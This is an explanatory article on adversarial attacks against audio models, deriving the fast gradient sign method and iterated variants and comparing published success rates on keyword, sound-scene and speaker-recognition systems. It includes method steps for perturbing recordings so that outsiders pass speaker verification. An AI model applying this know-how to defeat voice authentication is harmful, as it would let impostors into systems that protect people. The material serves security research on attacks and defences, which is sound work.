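# Universal adversarial perturbations and the fast gradient sign method as comparison attacks in audio security research

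## What is an adversarial perturbation of a sound, and how is its success measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal that an attacker computes and adds to an input to make a machine-learning model err. In audio, the input is a recording and the perturbation is noise, usually faint. A listener still hears the same word, street or speaker, but the model gives a different answer. Security researchers call this an evasion attack because the attacker changes only the model's input, not the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the modern method to 2013, when two research groups independently used gradients (explained below) to build such inputs. Early work dealt mostly with images, and Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, still found comparatively little on sound.

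Two simple attacks recur in later audio research. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters one recording in a single step that depends on the model's gradient. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed signal that makes a model err on most recordings. Researchers often run one or the other as a baseline beside a newer attack or against a new defence. These comparisons use the perturbation's size and success rate, but papers define both in several incompatible ways.

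### Recordings and models

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At the common rate of 16 kHz, one second of sound is 16,000 samples. Carlini and Wagner worked with 16-bit values, which run from −32,768 to 32,767. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) rescaled every recording to run from −1 to 1. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length as the recording x. The attack adds the two lists sample by sample, so the model receives x + δ instead of x.

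The models under attack differ mainly in what they output. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. Keyword classifiers pick among short commands (a standard collection, Google Speech Commands, has 35 one-second words), and environmental sound classifiers among labels such as "siren" or "drilling". Chen and colleagues describe three forms of speaker recognition. A closed-set system always names one of its enrolled speakers. A verification system has a single enrolled speaker and accepts or rejects each voice by comparing a score with a threshold. An open-set system either names an enrolled speaker or rejects the voice. Detectors of synthetic speech decide whether a voice is genuine or artificial.

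Unlike the other models, speech recognisers output text, so there is no fixed list of possible answers. This complicates both the attack and the scoring. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, splits the sound into 50 frames per second and outputs a probability for every character at every frame. A decoder then searches for the sentence that best fits those probabilities.

### Loss, gradient and what the attacker knows

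To find a harmful δ, an attacker needs a loss, a single number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given answer. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. For a recogniser like DeepSpeech, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a whole sentence. That probability is the sum over all the ways of spreading the sentence's characters across the frames.

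The gradient of the loss has one entry per sample of the recording. Each entry gives how steeply the loss changes as that sample increases. If the entry for sample 5,000 is 3, then raising that sample by 0.001 raises the loss by roughly 0.003. An attacker uses the gradient to change the recording while the model's parameters stay fixed, which is the reverse of how training uses gradients. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry.

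Many models first convert the waveform into a spectrogram or similar features, so an attacker who wants to perturb the samples has to backpropagate the gradient through that conversion. Some attacks perturb the features instead, and *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes one that did this with FGSM. A bound on features has different units from a bound on samples, so the two cannot be compared.

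An untargeted attack raises the loss on the right answer and succeeds if the system gives any wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an output beforehand and lowers the loss on it, and the attack succeeds only if the system produces that output. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech recognisers mostly uninteresting, because turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" achieves little. In speaker verification, however, Chen and colleagues point out that the two goals coincide, because there is only one enrolled speaker to impersonate.

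In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute exact gradients. NIST's definition also includes access to the training data. NIST defends this strong assumption as a way to test a system against the worst-case adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and can at most submit recordings and read the outputs. The attacker can still estimate gradients from those outputs, but this takes many queries. Chen and colleagues added 50 random noises to the recording at each step, read the resulting scores, and averaged the noises with weights that depended on those scores. Against one open-set system, the attack took 86 steps on average, or about 4,300 queries per recording.

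An attacker who cannot query the target model can compute a perturbation on a model of their own and hope that it also works on the target. A perturbation that does so is said to transfer. This is different from universality, which means that the same perturbation works on different recordings.

### How large is the perturbation?

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The maximum norm, written L∞, is the largest absolute value of the perturbation at any sample. The Euclidean norm, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared sample values. FGSM and its iterated forms cap the L∞ norm at a perturbation bound, ε.

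The L∞ and L2 norms can give very different measures of a perturbation's size. A one-second perturbation at 16 kHz that equals +0.001 or −0.001 at every sample has an L∞ norm of 0.001 and an L2 norm of 0.001 × √16,000, or about 0.126. A single-sample click of height 0.126, with silence everywhere else, has the same L2 norm but an L∞ norm 126 times as large. The L2 norm also grows with duration, so extending the first perturbation to ten seconds raises its L2 norm to 0.4, though it sounds no louder.

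The numerical value of a bound also depends on the scale of the audio samples. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) used bounds from 100 to 400, and *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognisers, lists earlier attacks with bounds of 100 and 400. These are 16-bit values. Dividing by 32,768 converts 100 and 400 to about 0.003 and 0.012 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a bound of 400 in one paper and 0.01 in another permit nearly the same noise. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) kept recordings between 0 and 1. That range is half as wide, so a perturbation of 0.01 on it is as strong as one of 0.02 on the −1 to 1 scale.

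Neither norm takes the recording into account, and a hiss that nobody notices under a shout is obvious under a whisper. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) supplies the comparison. Chen and colleagues define it as

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the recording / power of the perturbation),

in decibels, where power is the average of the squared samples. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. The square root of the power is the root-mean-square level, so the same ratio equals 20 · log₁₀ of one level over the other.

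An FGSM perturbation is +ε or −ε at every sample, so its squared value is always ε² and its root-mean-square level is exactly ε. Suppose the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1. At ε = 0.001, the speech level is 50 times the perturbation level, and the SNR is 20 · log₁₀(50), or about 34 dB. At ε = 0.01, the ratio is 5 and the SNR is about 14 dB. Each doubling of ε lowers the SNR by about 6 dB. The table also gives the peak measure discussed below, for speech whose highest peak is 0.5.

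| Bound ε (scale −1 to 1) | Same bound in 16-bit values | SNR, speech level 0.05 | Relative peak loudness, speech peak 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33 | 34 dB | −54 dB |
| 0.002 | 66 | 28 dB | −48 dB |
| 0.01 | 328 | 14 dB | −34 dB |
| 0.05 | 1,638 | 0 dB | −20 dB |

No perturbation within the bound can be stronger than one that sits at the bound everywhere, so for speech of that level these SNRs are the worst case. Other attacks often stay well clear of it. Chen and colleagues measured an average of about 31.5 dB at ε = 0.002, against the 28 dB in the table; recordings vary in level, and an iterated attack need not use its full allowance at every sample. (They gloss 31.5 dB as a perturbation of less than 0.071%. That is a ratio of powers. As a ratio of levels it is about 2.7%, which sounds less negligible.)

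The value of ε alone does not show how loud an attack was. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) compares FGSM and PGD, which repeats the FGSM step within the bound ε, with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the output. The SNR of the Carlini-Wagner recordings was about 30 dB higher on average.

Carlini and Wagner used another measure, relative peak loudness, which is the perturbation's highest peak in decibels minus the recording's. The result is negative for a quiet perturbation and falls as the perturbation gets quieter, whereas SNR rises. Their formula omits the absolute value of each sample, which *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) includes.

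Peak loudness and SNR are easy to confuse because both are in decibels. *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports a peak loudness of −33.96 dB at ε = 0.01, while the worked example gives an SNR of only 14 dB at the same bound. The figures differ because speech has peaks far above its average level, and a perturbation at the bound everywhere does not. The perturbation therefore looks about 20 dB quieter when its peak is compared with the peak of the speech than when their average powers are compared.

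Carlini and Wagner said that a relative loudness slightly below −30 dB is roughly the difference between a person talking and the background of a quiet room, and later papers repeat this comparison. Everyday sound levels are averages rather than peaks, so the comparison makes the perturbation seem quieter than it is. Xie and colleagues call even −18.84 dB, at ε = 0.05, quasi-imperceptible. A perturbation that used all of that bound would be as strong as the speech in the example.

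Perceptual scores are meant to predict what people would hear. The best known, PESQ, compares a degraded recording with the clean original and predicts the rating listeners would give. *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, specifies it for narrow-band telephone networks and speech codecs. That purpose does not cover an adversarial hiss on a wide-band recording, and a PESQ score for a dog bark or a street scene means little. The ITU withdrew the standard in January 2024 in favour of P.863.

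### What counts as success?

A success rate is the share of attacked recordings on which the attack reaches its stated goal. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their survey, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, that methods of calculating it vary. In the text, they define success for adversarial perturbations as the share of incorrect predictions, but the formula below it counts only recordings that receive the target label.

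In their untargeted attacks, Abdoli and colleagues count a perturbation as successful if the model assigns x + δ a different label from the one it assigns x, regardless of the true label. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it means that a perturbation succeeds even when it corrects the model's mistake on the clean recording.

Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, count any wrong label as a success, including errors the model would have made without the attack. Their keyword classifier was right on 98.37% of clean recordings and on 91.12% after FGSM, and they report a success rate of 8.88%. About 1.6 points of that rate are errors the classifier already made on clean recordings. This hardly matters for a good classifier, but their model for urban acoustic scenes had a clean accuracy of 76.65%,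 so an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 23%. Readers can correct for this only when a paper also gives the clean accuracy, and even then the counting is sometimes unclear. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, their accuracy and untargeted success rate for FGSM add up to about 93%, although by their definitions the sum should be 100%.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker chose, which is a harder test than causing any wrong label. In the same experiments on UrbanSound8K, PGD produced the chosen label on 30.21% of recordings, while the model still gave the correct label on 46.55%. The other 23% or so received a different wrong label, and an untargeted count would have included all of them, even those the model misclassified before the attack.

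In speaker recognition, the goal of an attack depends on the task. Chen and colleagues separately measure how often a system identifies the target speaker, how often a closed-set system no longer identifies the true speaker, and how often an open-set system fails to reject an outsider. Verification studies often report an increase in the false acceptance rate, which is the share of impostors' recordings that the system accepts. This rate is above zero even without an attack, and Chen and colleagues set their thresholds so that it was close to 10%. An attack on a synthetic speech detector succeeds when the detector classifies a fake voice as genuine.

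Definitions of success differ most for speech recognisers. Carlini and Wagner accepted only an exact match with the target sentence, with no misspellings or extra characters. Neekhara and colleagues, whose attack was untargeted, required a character error rate above 0.5, so a thoroughly garbled transcript counted as a success. This rate is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's transcription of the clean recording into its transcription of the perturbed one, divided by the length of the first transcription. The model's ordinary mistakes do not count, because the baseline is its own transcription rather than the correct text. Changing "test sentence" to "test sentense" replaces one of 13 characters, which gives a rate of about 0.08 and fails the test. Insertions can push the rate above 1.

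A baseline attack is a known attack that researchers run beside a new one, or against a new defence, as a reference point for the new result. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same models as their own method. Neekhara and colleagues also tested random noise with the same maximum amplitude as their universal perturbation, to check whether loudness alone explained the perturbation's success. The noise was much less effective than the perturbation, so loudness alone did not explain it.

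## How does the fast gradient sign method work?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss at one input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value of the input by ε in the direction of that sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed it for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). FGSM needs only one gradient per image, whereas the earlier attack ran a slow optimisation for each image, which made it impractical to train models on large numbers of adversarial examples.

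### Deriving the step

Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x whose correct label is y. The attacker wants the perturbation η that raises J the most while no entry of η is larger than ε in absolute value. For a neural network this problem is hard to solve exactly, so Goodfellow and colleagues replace the loss near x with its linear approximation:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ,

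where g is the gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) and n is the number of values in the input. The first term on the right is fixed. Each of the others contains a single entry of η, and the bound applies to each entry separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is ηᵢ = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|. Put together, the choices give

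η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

The method uses the sign of the gradient because it bounds the perturbation's maximum norm. This bound limits each audio sample separately, so a sample with a tiny gradient changes by as much as one with a large gradient. Under an L2 bound, a large change to one sample leaves less room for changes to the others, and the best step is proportional to the gradient itself.

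### The linear case

The simplest model to attack is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. Take the weights (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5) and the input (0.20, −0.10, 0.05, 0.30). The score is

0.40 + 0.10 + 0.025 − 0.45 = 0.075.

Assuming the positive score is correct, the attacker tries to lower it by decreasing the inputs with positive weights and increasing those with negative weights. With ε = 0.02, the perturbation is (−0.02, +0.02, −0.02, +0.02) and the new input is (0.18, −0.08, 0.03, 0.32). Each change lowers the score by 0.02 times the absolute value of its weight. Those absolute values sum to 5, so the score falls by 0.10, from 0.075 to −0.025, and the decision flips. Any ε above 0.015 would have flipped it.

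No other perturbation within the bound lowers this score further, so FGSM gives the exact optimum here. It is also optimal for logistic regression, which converts the score s into a probability. When the positive class is correct, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is nonlinear but always falls as s rises. The perturbation that lowers the score the most therefore also raises the loss the most. The gradient is the weight vector multiplied by a negative number, so its signs are the same at every input. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on images of 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error rate of logistic regression from 1.6% to 99%.

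Random noise of the same size usually changes the score much less. In the example, only two of the 16 ways to choose the four signs flip the decision at ε = 0.02. The gap widens as the input gets longer. Suppose a model has n weights, all of absolute size m. FGSM moves the score by εmn because the changes to all the samples move it in the same direction. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, so the average shift is zero and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is εm√n. FGSM therefore moves the score √n times as far, which is about 126 times for one second of sound at 16 kHz. If ε is 0.001 and m is 0.05, FGSM shifts the score for that second of sound by 0.8, while random signs typically shift it by about 0.006.

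(With unequal weights the advantage is somewhat smaller. In the four-weight example it is about 1.8, where equal weights would give 2.)

In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, Gong and Poellabauer (2017) used this argument to explain why raw audio should be especially easy to attack. Paralinguistics concerns how people speak, such as the emotion in a voice, rather than what they say. Thirty seconds of audio at 44.1 kHz contains about 1.3 million samples, and a tiny change to each could add up to a large change in the output. The argument assumes that the average weight stays the same as the input grows. If a model with twice as many inputs has weights half as large, εmn does not change, although FGSM's advantage over random noise still grows.

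### Are neural networks close enough to linear?

A neural network is not a linear classifier, so the derivation leaves open how far its linear approximation holds. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it holds well enough to explain why adversarial examples exist. They argued that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, and that small changes to the input then add up across many dimensions, as they do in a linear classifier. Earlier explanations had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

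Goodfellow and colleagues' evidence was mainly that the attack worked. In 2014, they tested it on MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, a quarter of the whole pixel range. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A shallow softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final conversion into probabilities, misclassified 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. They defended using 0.25 on MNIST by arguing that nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank, and that people still read the perturbed digits easily.

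They also varied ε for a single digit and plotted the maxout network's score for each of the ten classes. The scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. On this view, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, which would also help explain why perturbations transfer between models. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified a perturbed digit, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

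In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output within each region is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses from one region into another. They applied it to the line from an image to its FGSM version, and to the line from the same image to a version with random noise of the same size.

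The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many regions, usually more than the random line did. If the linear explanation were literally true, both images would lie in the same region. For normally trained networks on one of the two image collections, the median ratio of FGSM to random crossings was 1.36. The lower quartile was 0.99, so for about a quarter of the lines the FGSM direction was no more nonlinear than the random one.

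Sotoudeh and Thakur also checked how much the slope varies between regions, since crossing many regions would matter little if the slope stayed nearly the same. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients between it and the FGSM image. The average error was above 250%, so the linear approximation described the loss badly even over this short distance. They also found that networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had up to five times fewer regions along such lines. This seems to conflict with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, though Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether the linearity causes the robustness.

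I think it would be a mistake to read these results as showing that FGSM should not work.

For the attack to work, the step only has to raise the loss, which it does if the gradients along the way agree, on balance, with the signs of the gradient at the starting point. The gradient can therefore change during the step. For example, a gradient that triples in length without changing direction differs from the original by 200%, but the step then raises the loss more than the approximation predicts.

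A single step works less well when the gradient's signs change along the way. Suppose that raising a sample increases the loss for the first 0.003 and decreases it after that. FGSM with ε = 0.01 still moves the sample by the full 0.01, past the best point, and the loss may end up lower than it began. A larger ε therefore does not always make the attack stronger on a nonlinear model, unlike on a linear one.

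### The steps on a recording

To attack a waveform, an attacker applies the formula to audio samples instead of pixels:

1. Run the recording through the whole system, including any conversion into features, and compute the loss on the correct label.
2. Backpropagate from the loss through the network to the features, and from the features to the individual samples.
3. Take the sign of each entry of the resulting gradient.
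4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the recording.
5. Clip any sample that now lies outside the valid range.

The second step differs most from the image case. A typical front end cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, computes the strength of each frequency in each frame, groups the frequencies into bands spaced roughly to match human hearing (the mel scale), and takes logarithms. This gives a log-mel spectrogram. A further transform gives cepstral coefficients, a more compact description. The attacker must apply the chain rule through all of these operations. Since the frames overlap, the gradient for one sample sums the contributions from every frame that contains it.

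*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) reports that an earlier general attack could produce adversarial spectrograms but not adversarial audio, until Carlini and Wagner passed gradients through the cepstral step. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), which uses adversarial audio to stop automated speech recognisers from solving spoken puzzles, reused Carlini and Wagner's implementation to run FGSM and PGD on waveforms. Bhattacharya and colleagues also built their spectrogram computation so that gradients pass through it.

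*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists rounding the samples to coarse levels and MP3 compression among the operations that block the gradient. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation through it returns zeros, and the sign of zero gives the method no direction in which to change the audio.

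Recurrent networks, which process a recording in order and carry a memory forward, can cause a similar problem. When Gong and Poellabauer attacked one that gave each recording a single label, the gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples. An early sample's gradient is multiplied at every later time step, which shrinks it towards zero. Gong and Poellabauer concluded that only the end of the recording received a useful perturbation. They instead computed the gradient on a substitute network without recurrent layers and relied on the perturbation transferring to the original network.

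Clipping matters less because few samples in ordinary speech are close to the limit. At ε = 0.01, a sample at 0.995 can rise only to 1, which is half the intended change. Saving the result as a 16-bit file also has little effect at the usual bounds, because ε = 0.001 is about 33 times the smallest step the file can represent.

### Perturbing the spectrogram instead

An attacker can also stop the backpropagation at the features and apply FGSM there. This is simpler to compute, and it is enough if the attacker can feed features directly into the network. If the system accepts only sound, the attacker must also convert the perturbed features back into a waveform. *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018) did this with ε between 0.2 and 0.3 on mel features, and reconstructed the unperturbed recordings in the same way for reference.

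Researchers disagree about how much trouble the reconstruction causes. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) holds that it poses no technical difficulty, because a spectrogram and a waveform are two forms of the same signal. Gong and Poellabauer argued that feature extraction usually discards information, so the final change to the sound is the adversarial perturbation plus the reconstruction error, and the error can be larger than the perturbation. Cepstral features, for example, may describe a frame of 160 to 320 samples with only 13 to 39 numbers.

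The claim that audio is easy to reconstruct from a spectrogram is reasonable for Fourier spectrograms with their phases, and wrong for mel spectrograms. A Fourier transform gives each frequency a magnitude and a phase (the wave's position within its cycle), but spectrograms normally keep only the magnitude. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) saved the original phases, ran FGSM on the magnitudes, and then recombined the two. With no attack, this procedure reproduced the music almost perfectly, at an SNR above 90 dB. For mel spectrograms they had to estimate the phases with an iterative algorithm, and even the unattacked reconstructions had an SNR of only 8.7 dB. *WaveGuard* uses this distortion as a defence, converting incoming audio to a mel spectrogram and back in order to disrupt any perturbation.

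The perturbation can be audible even when the audio is reconstructed well. The FGSM music that Koerich and colleagues reconstructed with the original phases had an average SNR of 14.6 dB. Four listeners heard pairs of original and adversarial clips and on average noticed a difference in every pair, mostly describing it as slight background noise. The reported SNR for mel spectrograms was higher, at 42.7 dB, but it compares the perturbation with a reconstruction that was already noisy, and Koerich and colleagues call the figure misleading.

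The bound also has a different effect when FGSM perturbs features instead of the waveform. Adding 0.2 to the natural logarithm of a band's energy multiplies that energy by about 1.22, so loud bands change by far more than quiet ones, whereas FGSM on a waveform changes every sample by the same amount. Gong and Poellabauer therefore treat perturbing features and perturbing waveforms as different optimisation problems. A perturbation that is small in one form can be large in the other.

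### Targeted attacks and repeated steps

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss on the chosen label t and steps in the direction that lowers it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t)).

Carlini and Wagner tried FGSM on the DeepSpeech recogniser and found that one step did not produce the target sentence. They then measured the loss as they moved away from a recording in two directions, the FGSM direction and the direction of an adversarial example found earlier by iterative optimisation. The loss fell faster at first in the FGSM direction but then levelled off, while the other direction reached the target. They attributed this to the nonlinearity of the cepstral step and the recogniser's recurrent LSTM layers, although Goodfellow and colleagues had named LSTMs among the components that behave very linearly.

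FGSM did produce untargeted errors on the same recogniser. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any of a huge number of wrong transcripts, so a modest rise in the loss may be enough. A targeted attack has to produce a chosen sentence, which requires the right characters across many frames at once.

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe the two standard ways of doing so. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts at x₀ = x and repeats

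xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y))),

where α is the step size and the clipping keeps every sample within ε of its original value. Take a sample that starts at 0.30, with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.01. Two upward steps bring it to 0.32. A third would bring it to 0.33, and the clipping returns it to 0.32. If the sign of its gradient then changes, the next step takes it down to 0.31, a correction that FGSM cannot make. On the linear classifier above, the signs never change, so BIM ends at exactly the same point as FGSM and the extra steps gain nothing.

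Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update under this bound. It usually starts at a random point within ε of the recording, and an attacker can restart it from several such points in case one leads to a poor result. The targeted versions of both methods replace y with t and the plus sign with a minus sign.

The extra gradients can greatly increase the success rate. In the speaker verification tests of Bhattacharya and colleagues, with ε = 0.01 for both attacks, the untargeted success rate was 9.32% for FGSM and 99.60% for ten steps of PGD. Their step size was also 0.01, equal to the bound, so a PGD run that starts from the original recording makes the FGSM perturbation in its first step and revises it in the other nine.

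Current audio papers use the same names for different versions of these attacks. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) starts PGD from the unaltered recording, which makes it BIM under a maximum-norm bound, and also runs a version with an L2 bound. Its other attack, MI-FGSM, adds momentum by accumulating the gradients from successive steps and taking the sign of the running total, so one unusual gradient has less influence on the direction. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues keep the sign and the clipping, but multiply each frequency band of a mel spectrogram by a factor instead of adding noise. Each factor starts at 1, stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and is constant over time. The attack adjusts only 64 or 128 numbers, one per band, and the result resembles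 a change of microphone or room more than a hiss.

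## How often does the fast gradient sign method fool audio classifiers?

FGSM has no typical success rate on audio. In June 2026, Bhattacharya and colleagues ran it on four tasks at the same perturbation bound, and its untargeted success rate ranged from 8.88% to 84.04%. In *AS2T*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked a single speaker recognition model at a single bound and still recorded rates from 0% to 95%, depending on whose voice they altered, which loss they used and what output they wanted.

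### Four tasks at one bound

Bhattacharya and colleagues mainly tested a new attack, in which a trained network perturbs the compressed form of a sound inside a neural audio codec. Their baselines included FGSM and ten steps of PGD, both at ε = 0.01, and 50 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

In the keyword test, Bhattacharya and colleagues attacked an Audio Spectrogram Transformer, a network that processes a spectrogram in patches, using 4,273 one-second recordings from Google Speech Commands. In the two environmental sound tests, they attacked CNN14, a convolutional network that other researchers had trained on general audio. They retrained its last layers for each task. One of these tests used 936 clips of city noises from UrbanSound8K, and the other used 4,185 ten-second clips from TAU Urban Acoustic Scenes 2019, labeled by type of place. Both datasets have ten classes.

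The speaker verification experiments used LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and a network called ECAPA-TDNN. This network turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The system compares two embeddings by the angle between them.

| Task | Victim model and clean accuracy | Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Seconds per recording |
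|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | Audio Spectrogram Transformer, 98.37% | FGSM | 8.88% | 3.63% | 0.95 |
| | | PGD | 45.65% | 12.63% | 2.49 |
| | | Carlini-Wagner | 77.60% | 66.22% | 13.27 |
| UrbanSound8K | CNN14, 86.22% | FGSM | 44.86% | 12.16% | 0.71 |
| | | PGD | 50.06% | 30.21% | 1.24 |
| | | Carlini-Wagner | 94.67% | 92.21% | 6.14 |
| Urban scenes | CNN14, 76.65% | FGSM | 84.04% | 14.67% | 1.89 |
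| | | PGD | 92.21% | 77.27% | 6.55 |
| | | Carlini-Wagner | 99.84% | 96.65% | 38.55 |
| Speaker verification | ECAPA-TDNN, 99.66% | FGSM | 9.32% | 2.06% | 0.08 |
| | | PGD | 99.60% | 12.43% | 1.98 |
| | | Carlini-Wagner | 99.95% | 82.64% | 66.20 |

FGSM was the weakest of the three attacks on every task and for both goals. Its two high untargeted success rates came from the two least accurate classifiers, so ordinary mistakes may have inflated them. The share of correct answers each classifier lost under attack provides a check. On urban scenes, FGSM reduced accuracy from 76.65% to 13.31%, a loss of about 83% of the correct answers. The losses were 44% on UrbanSound8K, 9% on speaker verification and 7% on Speech Commands. These losses are close to the reported success rates, so ordinary mistakes do not explain the differences between tasks.

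The table probably mixes two ways of counting. The Speech Commands rate includes the classifier's ordinary mistakes. For UrbanSound8K, Bhattacharya and colleagues seem to have counted only recordings that the classifier originally got right, because PGD lowered accuracy from 86.22% to 43.06%, and that drop divided by 86.22% gives the reported 50.06%.

FGSM's targeted rates need a different correction, because an attack that scrambles the output will sometimes produce the chosen label by luck. Its highest targeted rate, 14.67% on urban scenes, is not far above chance. About 85% of those recordings had a wrong label, and about one in six of the wrong labels was the chosen one, compared with one in nine if they had been spread evenly over the nine other classes. On Speech Commands the targeted rate was only 3.63%, but just 6.54% of recordings had a wrong label. More than half of those had the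 chosen label, compared with one in 34 if the wrong labels had been spread evenly.

PGD's modest results on Speech Commands and UrbanSound8K may be due to its step size, which equalled the whole bound. If PGD starts from the original recording, each sample can only be unchanged, 0.01 higher or 0.01 lower. It cannot take a value in between, even if the loss is highest there. Such coarse steps are not always a problem, since PGD still had a 99.60% success rate on speaker verification. But they make the five-point gap between FGSM and PGD on UrbanSound8K weak evidence that one step is nearly as good as ten. With 936 clips, a rate near 45% also has a sampling error of about three points either way.

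The Carlini-Wagner rates are not directly comparable with FGSM's either. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, and Bhattacharya and colleagues do not report SNR or any other measure of loudness for any of the attacks, so its perturbations could be quieter or louder than FGSM's. They also ran it with a fixed trade-off between perturbation size and attack success, whereas in *AS2T* Chen and colleagues searched for the best trade-off and ran 900 to 9,000 iterations.

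The timings are useful only for ranking the attacks by speed. Ten PGD steps require ten gradients, so they should take about ten times as long as FGSM. In the table they take 1.7 to 3.5 times as long on the first three tasks, which suggests that each measurement includes a large fixed overhead. On speaker verification they take about 25 times as long, which a fixed overhead cannot explain. Bhattacharya and colleagues used two types of graphics card, and a difference in hardware or batching might explain this.

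### Earlier results on speaker recognition

Older tests of speaker recognition found much higher success rates for FGSM at smaller bounds. In *FoolHD*, Shamsabadi, Teixeira and colleagues (2020) attacked a network that identifies which of 250 speakers is talking. The network identified the speaker correctly in 98.3% of 2,500 clean four-second clips. At ε = 0.004, untargeted attacks succeeded 63.6% of the time with FGSM and 100% of the time with ten steps of BIM.

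BIM's recordings also had a slightly better average PESQ score than FGSM's (3.36 against 3.21), so the extra steps raised the success rate without making the recordings sound worse, at least by that measure. Shamsabadi and colleagues' own attack, which trains a network to hide a perturbation in each recording, succeeded on 99.6% of recordings with a PESQ score of 4.37.

The tests in *AS2T* show how quickly attack success rises after the first step. Chen and colleagues attacked an ECAPA model with ten enrolled speakers at ε = 0.002, and compared FGSM with PGD of two to five steps. Each PGD step was 0.0004, a fifth of ε. They varied the task, the goal, the loss, and whether the altered voice belonged to an enrolled speaker or an outsider. The table gives a selection of the results, and its last four rows are for the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of a label's probability.

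| Task and goal | FGSM | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open set: an outsider passes as any enrolled speaker | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Verification: the system rejects the enrolled speaker | 68.7% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Verification: an outsider passes as the enrolled speaker | 56.9% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Closed set: an outsider passes as the least similar speaker | 57.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
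| Closed set: an enrolled speaker passes as anyone else | 28.2% | 82.5% | 96.2% |
| Closed set: an enrolled speaker passes as the least similar speaker | 1.3% | 64.4% | 90.4% |
| Open set: an enrolled speaker passes as the least similar speaker | 0.1% | 46.6% | 85.8% |

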